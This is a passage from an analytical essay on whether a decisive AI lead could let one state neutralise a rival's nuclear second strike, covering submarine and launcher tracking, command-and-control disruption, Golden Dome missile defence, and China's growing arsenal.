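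The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about international cooperation. Qing Yuan criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and recommends that governments build trust by working together first on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and public health. Qing Yuan does not threaten force or claim that American superintelligence would leave China defenceless. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

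Chinese officials also worry about what American AI can do when it works as intended. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. His concern resembles the fear of subnuclear dominance, though he proposed strengthening China's own AI security in response.

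Outside the government, opinion varies. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that the technology company Alibaba has publicly embraced superintelligence, which challenges the common view that China cares only about practical applications. In a February 2026 interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted in China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that superintelligence would be harder to control than human-level AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. Anyone in the Chinese leadership who agrees with Di has good reason to wait for the American industry to collapse rather than bomb it.

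Some people in China do fear a permanent monopoly. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post spread widely and drew mostly supportive comments, but it is one employee's opinion about an American company.

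None of this shows that Chinese leaders think a rival's lead in AI would justify an attack. The lack of such evidence is only a weak sign that they don't, because a government considering sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### What American leaders appear to believe

American leaders talk more about winning. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, collects several official statements. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the president's AI adviser David Sacks said the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order that November compared the task in urgency to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins."

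Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would not slow down. The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An American official who talks about "superintelligence" may mean the AI that companies already sell. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an order of 29 September directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so his use of it reveals little about what he expects from AI.

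Trump became more cautious in November. After meeting Xi again, in Shenzhen, he said the technology "may be too super" and announced that the two countries would set up joint guardrails, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Such a rule might reduce the danger of an accident, but it would not limit how far either country could pull ahead.

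Trump's decisions about chips suggest he did not expect Chinese AI to put the United States at China's mercy. In December 2025 he announced that his administration would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision on the assumption that no breakthrough was near. By November 2026 Trump wanted China to get only older chips and said he could accept selling it none, though he still worried that refusing to sell would lead China to make its own chips.

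## Could AI take away a rival's second strike?

If the winner of the AI race could use AI to find, disable or intercept the loser's retaliatory nuclear weapons, the loser would no longer be safe from conquest.

Specialists disagree about how likely AI is to take away a rival's second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed the possible routes with 80,000 Hours in March 2026 and thought a disarming first strike would remain extremely difficult, although very fast progress in AI could open dangerous gaps. In June, Pimpale (2026) argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make such a strike feasible by the mid-2030s.

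The worry that technology could take away a rival's second strike is older than the current AI boom. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that computers had already undermined the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles threaten weapons in hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatens hidden weapons. In 2006, Lieber and Press had modelled an American surprise attack on Russia's forces, which were then in poor condition. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, they calculated that the attack would take about 2,900 warheads, more than three-quarters of all those the United States has today. They also made several optimistic assumptions.

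Silos are the easiest targets because their locations are known. In 1983 a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. AI matters more for hidden weapons, the communications that would carry their launch orders, and the defences their warheads would have to get through.

### Finding submarines

An attacker would have to find every missile submarine at sea at about the same time. A submerged submarine makes a little noise, its steel hull slightly distorts the local magnetic field, and in some conditions it leaves a faint wake that radar satellites might pick up. AI could combine thousands of these weak signals and guide underwater drones to follow whatever it found. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that swarms of such drones could eventually expose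 even American submarines.

Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could build enough underwater drones to track submarines. Most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. A network covering the oceans would also need sensors in waters the defender patrols, where it could sabotage them. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Pimpale concedes that satellites would catch only glimpses of a submarine, so the attacker would still need drones to follow it.

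In the most detailed recent study, *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years. He thinks ocean noise limits what software can detect, since a detector sensitive enough to catch fainter sounds will also raise more false alarms. Sonar has improved, but submarines have become so quiet that the distance at which they can hear each other seems to be shrinking, and they occasionally collide.

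Stefanick also thinks new sensors will help the defender more than the attacker, because they are easier to install and maintain close to home. China and Russia already keep their missile submarines in nearby seas, where aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. Better sensors there would reveal American submarines that came to hunt the missile submarines. But ships that guard missile submarines can't do much else.

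American submarines are safer than Chinese or Russian ones because they are quieter and sail straight into open ocean, while Chinese and Russian submarines leave from ports close to American allies. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. Pimpale writes that by the 1980s it could follow almost all the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Winter-Levy thinks the United States was never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but accepts that the Soviets were slow to respond. A similar gap could open again, although the United States would have fewer attack submarines to exploit it. It had 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

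### Tracking mobile missiles

Truck-mounted missiles look more vulnerable than submarines, because satellites can photograph roads. Imaging satellites have become much cheaper, as Fetter and Sankaran (2024) describe in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. A French satellite of the late 1980s cost $200 million to build, and its images could show objects about 10 metres across. The American company Planet now operates satellites that cost less than $5 million each and can show objects half a metre across. Its 21 satellites of this type can photograph a given place six times a day, and the company plans to increase that to 30 times a day.

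More frequent pictures shrink the area that an attacker has to search. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour could be up to 200 kilometres away four hours after a photograph. After 48 minutes, the interval at 30 pictures a day, it could be at most 40 kilometres away, so the area to search is 25 times smaller. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

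American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than human analysts can examine. AI could go through it much faster, and it would have plenty of examples of Chinese launchers to learn from, since China parades them through Beijing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that advanced technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack even mobile nuclear forces.

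Most of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, move at night or under cloud, and drive faster. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could reach in a given time. Radar satellites can see through darkness and cloud, but *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, found that they too are vulnerable to countermeasures that are inexpensive or already available. MacDonald thought such satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), written before satellites became cheap, Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's missiles continuously. But he also thought the American arsenal was so large that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack anyway.

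AI could also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, calls systems that do this "fog-of-war machines". According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, they would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. Geist thinks that total awareness of a battlefield is unattainable, and that some of the search problems may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. But an attacker that relied on AI to pick out real launchers could never be sure that the other side's AI hadn't fooled it.

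None of these tricks helps a launcher that stays in its garage. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile missiles at known bases in peacetime and disperse them when they expect trouble. A surprise attack would therefore catch most of them at their bases, and the few submarines at sea would be the hardest remaining targets.

### Disrupting nuclear command and control

An attacker might leave some weapons intact if it could stop the order to fire them. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, people and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and order its forces to act. In the United States, it includes more than 150 separate systems, such as satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radars, command posts and radio links.

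AI is already good at finding weaknesses in software, and Pimpale and Winter-Levy both think it could help an attacker most through cyberattacks. Those attacks would most likely help by delaying the rival's launch. Russia, China and the United States all allow for launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. Confusing the warning system for even a short time could leave those missiles in their silos when the attack hit. Pimpale considers such a delay necessary for a disarming strike but not sufficient, because the attacker would still have to deal with every weapon that survived.

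It is also the hardest route to rely on. If an attacker tests its malware on the real target, the victim may notice and conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. The attacker could practise on a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret networks in the world. These networks use different software and frequencies, partly so that no single flaw can disable them all, and some equipment may not be digital. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. New technology can also strengthen these systems. Fetter and Sankaran expect states to replace a handful of vulnerable warning and communications satellites with large constellations, which would be much harder to disable.

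Even an attack that completely cut off a government from its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. According to Pimpale, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker if the leadership fell silent, although popular accounts describe it as fully automatic. Cutting off a government with such arrangements could trigger the retaliation the attacker hoped to avoid.

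### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence is the only way to stop weapons already in flight. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at every warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent, if each shot's success were independent of the others. The 44 interceptors would then cover 11 warheads, with only a 63 percent chance of stopping them all.

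Decoys make interception even harder. Once a missile's engines stop, it releases its warheads into space, possibly along with dozens of light objects that look like warheads to a sensor. The warheads and decoys fly together for 30 to 45 minutes, and nobody has shown a reliable way to tell them apart. In War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about 70 years. The country has not yet shown that any of its systems could stop even one long-range missile in the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future.

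In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile defence programme, now called Golden Dome, meant to protect the United States from missiles of every kind and from any country. According to the American Institute of Physics, this was a major change from the earlier policy of defending only against small attacks by countries such as North Korea.

Golden Dome's most ambitious part is a fleet of armed satellites that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so a satellite must already be close by. But satellites in low orbits keep moving, so most of the fleet would be too far away at any given time. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that engaging just 10 missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites.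 Each would last about five years, so the government would have to replace nearly 1,600 every year.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with about 60 percent going to the armed satellites. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that the office told Congress even this system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects to spend about $185 billion through 2035, presumably on a much smaller system.

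Guetlein plans to have only a modest system working by 2028. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first stage will connect and upgrade existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a strike aimed at killing America's leaders. Technologies that aren't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons, belong to a second stage in 2035. The 2028 date may also slip, because an August 2026 Congressional Research Service report, as summarised by the congressional tracking service Legis1, found that producing interceptors, forming units and choosing bases would each take several years.

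The armed satellites may not be built. The Space Force signed contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies in April 2026. By the end of November it had dropped several of them from parts of the competition after poor early results, including SpaceX from the software part, according to UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US*. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the satellites unless they are affordable. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* reports that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, question both the cost and the need. Funding was already uncertain, because 98 percent of the $17.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for the programme's main fund for 2027 depends on a special budget bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the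 Golden Dome Program*.

AI could improve missile defence somewhat. It could predict a missile's path faster, help design lighter interceptors and perhaps learn to recognise decoys. But it would need good data on Russian and Chinese decoys, and those countries can hide their tests or stage misleading ones. They can also use weapons that missile defence can't stop, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

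A rival may still have reason to fear a weak missile shield, because one that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. In April 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard that Golden Dome would protect America's own second strike, but Chinese planners can't assume it would serve only that defensive purpose.

### The case for a large AI lead

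Pimpale accepts most of these difficulties but thinks the main obstacle is cost. A state with enough money could monitor the oceans, track every launcher and put large numbers of interceptors in space, and AI might make all of that much cheaper.

The argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, building more interceptors makes sense. Pimpale's case therefore requires a lead in AI, because if both sides had the same AI, the price of missiles would fall too.

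As evidence that prices could fall this far, Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. Most of this is office work that AI might do. Components could also get cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The price is high because the maker has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales.

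Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of their current costs on production, so their costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths as well. Some of that is possible, since production includes office work and overpriced components. But in Pimpale's example, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. With only a tenfold cut, it would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the attacker would still have to pay for extra shots and for decoys.

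The armed satellites look even less favourable. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At the Congressional Budget Office's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, they could engage about 130 missiles launched together. At $22 million per satellite, each missile the rival added would require $17 billion of new satellites. Even if satellite prices fell tenfold, the new satellites would cost $1.7 billion, far more than a missile. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites the American Physical Society's higher estimate of at least 1,600 interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile. So the defence could work only if the first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the rival's arsenal, as Pimpale envisions.

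Pimpale also thinks that more accurate missiles would make leaders more willing to attack. Cold War planners used very powerful warheads because their missiles often missed, and the fallout would have killed millions. Accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might kill tens of thousands. That could weaken one restraint on a first strike, although it would not reduce the danger of retaliation.

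### Speed, construction and certainty

Both sides agree that an attacker would have to disable the defender's submarines, launchers, silos and communications at the same time. They differ on whether the defender would have time to respond and how sure of success the attacker would have to be.

Winter-Levy compares how fast a leading state can turn AI into a military advantage with how fast its rivals can adapt. If the leader is faster, its rivals are vulnerable for a time. Pimpale expects this, because better AI would let the attacker answer each countermeasure sooner than the defender could devise the next one. Winter-Levy thinks the defender usually has the easier job, because it doesn't need the best AI to build dummy trucks or hang nets over a road, and the attacker has to defeat all of the defender's countermeasures at once.

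Construction would slow an attacker down no matter how capable its AI became. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, and acknowledges that the speed of physical experiments would limit progress. Satellites require factories and rockets, and rivals would see the launches. But if new software made the United States much better at interpreting images it already collects, China might not find out. Tracking of mobile missiles could therefore improve rapidly with little warning, while a working missile shield would take years to build and rivals would see the work.

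The certainty a leader would demand matters at least as much. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent raises the chance of complete success to 90 percent. Under the earlier formula for a first strike, with nuclear war as a loss of 100 and acting itself as a loss of 2, the prize needed to justify an attack falls from about 176 to about 13.

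So a fairly small improvement could turn an absurd gamble into a tempting one, at least for a leader who trusted the numbers. Lalwani asked what an American president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The chances of missing each launcher are unlikely to be independent, because one mistake in the system could hide dozens at once. Fear of public opinion could also hold a president back, as Winter-Levy thinks it did during the American nuclear monopoly.

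### Is destroying most of an arsenal enough?

The formula treats any failure as a full nuclear war. Supporters of damage limitation disagree because they see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Rodriguez gave Winter-Levy the example of a rival with 300 weapons. A country that could reliably destroy 295 of them would face a very different decision from one that had to expect to face all 300.

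Most academic specialists take the opposing view and stress mutual vulnerability. They think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine-tenths gains little. Trying to destroy them also frightens the rival into building more weapons and firing them sooner. Damage limitation has nonetheless long been US policy. Its supporters argue that a president who expects to lose fewer cities can more easily make credible threats.

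The dispute comes partly from a disagreement about technology. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation describes two groups of specialists. One thinks that better missiles and sensors will inevitably make weapons harder to protect, while the other thinks that sensible spending can keep even a small arsenal safe. They also tend to disagree about whether the United States should pursue damage limitation at all. But better sensors can't determine how many cities a government would sacrifice for Taiwan or for its own survival, which Winter-Levy regards as a political question.

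If damage limitation is worthwhile, AI becomes threatening much sooner. With the same invented numbers, suppose a first strike has a 37 percent chance of complete success, but the few weapons that survive a failed strike would cause a loss of 20 instead of 100. The prize needed to justify the strike drops from about 176 to about 40. Chinese leaders would then have cause to worry once they thought an American president might consider the remaining damage acceptable, even if they doubted that American AI could find every launcher.

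### Closing windows

A state's behaviour depends on what it thinks AI will do, which may be quite wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks countries take with AI in nuclear forces. Pimpale expects states to react before anyone has finished building the satellites and interceptors, for example by enlarging their arsenals or targeting a rival's AI industry.

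A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI has two reasons to attack the rival's datacenters early, a situation strategists describe as a closing window. First, it can still retaliate, which discourages the rival from answering with nuclear weapons. Second, destroying a datacenter may achieve little once the rival has trained a sufficiently capable system and copied it elsewhere.

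The earlier rule for attacks on datacenters shows how this window affects the decision to attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being disarmed would be a loss of 90, an attack would bring a loss of 7, and attacking now would avert 30 percent of the danger. Attacking is then worthwhile if leaders put the chance of being disarmed above 26 percent. If they wait until an attack would avert only 10 percent of the danger, that threshold rises to 78 percent. To attack in time, leaders have to act on a guess, because an attack may no longer work once they have good evidence.

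The United States faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to testing its first atomic bomb. President John F. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be far more dangerous, and his officials studied ways to stop it, from diplomatic pressure to air strikes and sabotage. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

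By April 1964, under President Lyndon Johnson, State Department planners had concluded that China's first weapons would not change the balance of power enough to justify the great political damage or military risks of an attack. The Americans were also unsure that they had found all the important sites, and China could rebuild any they destroyed, so even a successful attack might delay its program by only a few years. In September, Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone, though they left open the possibility of acting if war broke out for another reason. They approached the Soviet Union again, without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

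The United States let China build the bomb. Its leaders had judged that the danger was tolerable and that an attack would only postpone it. Both judgements could apply to AI, since a state that lost datacenters could also rebuild. But American officials knew that a few Chinese bombs could not disarm the United States. A Chinese government that expected to be disarmed by American AI would have a stronger motive to attack than Kennedy had. An attack would also be much more dangerous for China than it would have been for the United States in 1964, when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

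### Cheaper ways to keep a second strike

A state that fears for its second strike can protect it instead of attacking the source of the threat. It can build more warheads, launchers and decoys, keep more submarines at sea, or disperse its mobile missiles in peacetime. It can also adopt launch on warning, or let lower-ranking officers fire if they lose contact with the capital. Some of these steps could begin within days.

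Pimpale doubts that building more would work for long against an opponent with much cheaper weapons, because each new silo might cost more than the missiles or interceptors needed to defeat it. This argument depends on the large price cuts discussed above, and it applies least to decoys and nets. Pimpale also considers a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the compute used for military research, but thinks the leading state would have little reason to sign one.

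The remedies have their own dangers. The Congressional Research Service (2025) distinguishes crisis stability, in which neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, from arms race stability, in which neither has a reason to build more. Adding warheads may preserve crisis stability but weaken arms race stability. It costs money and deepens distrust, and the rival may respond by building more weapons.

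Other remedies make an accidental war more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. Crews that keep radio silence to avoid detection are harder to recall or correct. If junior officers can launch on their own, fewer people have to make a mistake for a war to start. Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and several past alarms have been false. In 1980 a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of hundreds of incoming missiles. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a second call that the report was an error. In 1983 sunlight reflected off clouds triggered a false launch warning from a Soviet satellite.

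These dangers still look smaller than those of attacking a nuclear power. Suppose the remedies added a 0.2 percent chance of nuclear war each year. The total would take about 26 years to reach 5 percent, the risk assumed earlier for a single attack on datacenters. At 1 percent a year, it would take only about five years. A government would therefore gain a great deal by not attacking if it relied on decoys and more submarines, but might gain little if it relied on hair-trigger alerts.

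But decoys and submarines take time to build, and a state has to know that it needs them. If a rival secretly developed AI that could find mobile launchers, their owner would have no reason to hide them better. If the owner found out during a crisis, it could immediately disperse its launchers and raise its alert level, and the rival might see those steps as preparations for war.

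## How the size of China's arsenal changes the calculation

China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, the only other country with frontier AI. American AI that was good at finding and destroying nuclear weapons would therefore threaten China's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack before equally good Chinese AI threatened America's. But China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019, which makes the country harder to disarm and may change how its leaders see American datacenters.

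### Warheads, launchers and range

Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | about 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 475 | 400 | 324 |
| Missile submarines | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 72 | 280 | 208 |

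China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but many of them are probably empty silos. Some of its 620 warheads also can't reach the American mainland. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) assigns about 409 warheads to land-based missiles that can reach all or most of the 48 contiguous states. Another 100 are for the DF-26, a truck-mounted missile that can reach Guam but not the mainland, and 20 are for bombers, which also lack the range.

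The 72 warheads on submarines are a borderline case. The submarines' newest missile, the JL-3, flies about 10,000 kilometres. It could hit the north-western United States from the Bohai Sea, off northern China, but could not reach the US mainland from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base. The other 19 warheads are probably for missiles that aren't in service yet.

Most of the arsenal's recent growth is in silos. Since 2020 China has been building three fields in its northern deserts, with 320 silos about three kilometres apart. The fields lie deeper inland than nearly all its other bases for intercontinental missiles, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) estimates that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite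 images and found no widespread loading, though they accept that they could have missed it. They assign 150 warheads to these silos. Without those warheads, China would have about 260 for land-based missiles that can reach the US mainland.

### How fast the arsenal is growing

The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year to reach that number, but Kristensen and Korda think it added only about 20 in 2025. According to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China had about 400 intercontinental missiles and might have 700 by 2035.

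American forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it thought China might have over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. The Pentagon then expected the arsenal to double within a decade, but by its count the arsenal roughly tripled in four years. The Pentagon's recent reports omit its earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. Even 1,500 would be less than half the current American stockpile.

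China already has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. It would need to produce more to go far beyond that, and the two reactors that could make the plutonium are behind schedule. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) reports that China has never accepted limits on its arsenal, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

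Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, attributes the growth to a change in China's main adversary. China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and stopped once it could strike back at Soviet cities. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, then close to being an ally. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016 they decided to build a much larger force. Zhang thinks they worried above all that American counterforce and missile defences would leave them unable to retaliate.

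China's nuclear build-up began before the current AI boom, but it came from a fear of vulnerability that AI might now make worse. Some American officials suspect other motives, such as matching the United States or coercing China's neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) has also questioned whether China still wants only a stable nuclear balance. If China wants warheads for prestige or coercion, the size of its arsenal is a poor guide to how vulnerable its leaders feel.

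### Stored warheads and early warning

In peacetime China could fire very few of its warheads immediately. It stores nearly all of them separately from their missiles, many in a hardened depot in the Qinling mountains. About 34 may be ready, either on a submarine or with land units on exercise. In a crisis the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would raise the alert level in stages and release warheads to the missile brigades.

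China's missile submarines are sometimes all in port. American officials describe their patrols since 2021 as nearly continuous, but Kristensen and colleagues found all six in satellite images from 8 March 2026, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. If a surprise attack had come that day, China would have had no missile submarines at sea.

China is preparing to respond faster to a nuclear attack. The US Department of Defense says China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which resembles launch on warning. Satellites would detect the heat of an enemy missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars would then confirm the attack. Such a system would make the new silos much more useful because, even though their locations are known, China could launch the missiles in them before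 they were destroyed.

China's warning time would depend on where the attack came from. A missile from the American mainland would take about half an hour to arrive. Pimpale estimates that one fired from a submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. Early warning would therefore help China most against the missiles that take longest to arrive.

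Chinese forces have practised for both situations. In December 2024 they fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. In a 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander launched on the spot instead of trying to move away.

Kristensen and colleagues don't think this proves that China has adopted launch on warning. China may only want to be able to disperse and fire quickly once a crisis has begun, and they see little sign that it has abandoned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. To launch on warning in peacetime, Xi would also have to keep warheads on missiles. They doubt he would do that after purging so many senior officers of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles.

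### How much of the force would survive

China has traditionally aimed for what Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, call assured retaliation, a second-strike capability without any plan to win a nuclear war or match the enemy's numbers. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, found that China wanted the smallest arsenal that could assure retaliation, partly to avoid an arms race. China also left some doubt about how it would respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, to discourage the United States from trying one.

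China has since greatly raised its estimate of the smallest arsenal it needs. Lyle Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, sees the build-up as a significant adjustment of China's old strategy of minimum deterrence. That fits Zhang's account, since surviving modern American sensors and missiles takes a larger force than surviving a Soviet attack did. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that Chinese experts have worried about American missile defence and precision weapons for decades.

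It is doubtful that China ever achieved assured retaliation. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what China could fire back after an American first strike. He found that successful retaliation had never been assured and still wasn't. Wu concluded that Chinese leaders had been content with a lower standard, which he called first-strike uncertainty, in which no American president could be sure that a first strike would prevent every Chinese missile from getting through.

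In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter asked whether the United States should try to keep its ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. They expected that ability to shrink as China improved its forces, and thought the benefits of preserving it would be small. The ability could also be dangerous in a crisis, because a president who could limit the damage only by striking early would be under pressure to do so.

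These studies leave out the new silo fields, which greatly increase the number of warheads an American first strike would need. China is also expanding its older silos, for liquid-fuelled missiles, from 18 to 48. When it finishes, it will have 368 silos. If American planners aimed two warheads at each one to allow for misses, they would use 736, or about two-fifths of the warheads the United States now has deployed. They would have to target empty silos too, unless they knew which ones were empty, and they would still need warheads for China's mobile launchers and to deter Russia.

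### What extra launchers achieve

In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons had a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all n launchers is pⁿ, where p is the chance of destroying each one. With 300 launchers and the same 99 percent chance for each, it falls to 5 percent. The table also shows the result for 475 launchers, the number China now has for intercontinental missiles, assuming that all of them are armed.

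| Launchers | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most two survive | Chance that none survives if p is 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37 percent | 92 percent | 90 percent |
| 300 | 3 | 5 percent | 42 percent | 74 percent |
| 475 | 5 | 1 percent | 15 percent | 62 percent |

A force of 300 launchers would strongly deter a president who insisted on destroying every one. A president who could accept up to two surviving launchers would have a 42 percent chance of success, but the survivors might still destroy several cities, since some Chinese missiles can carry as many as five warheads.

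Better technology can cancel the advantage of a larger arsenal. If AI cut the attacker's failure rate against each launcher from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, China would need 3,000 launchers instead of 300 to keep the chance of losing them all at 5 percent. It could not build that many in a few years, so it would have to make each launcher harder to find or hit.

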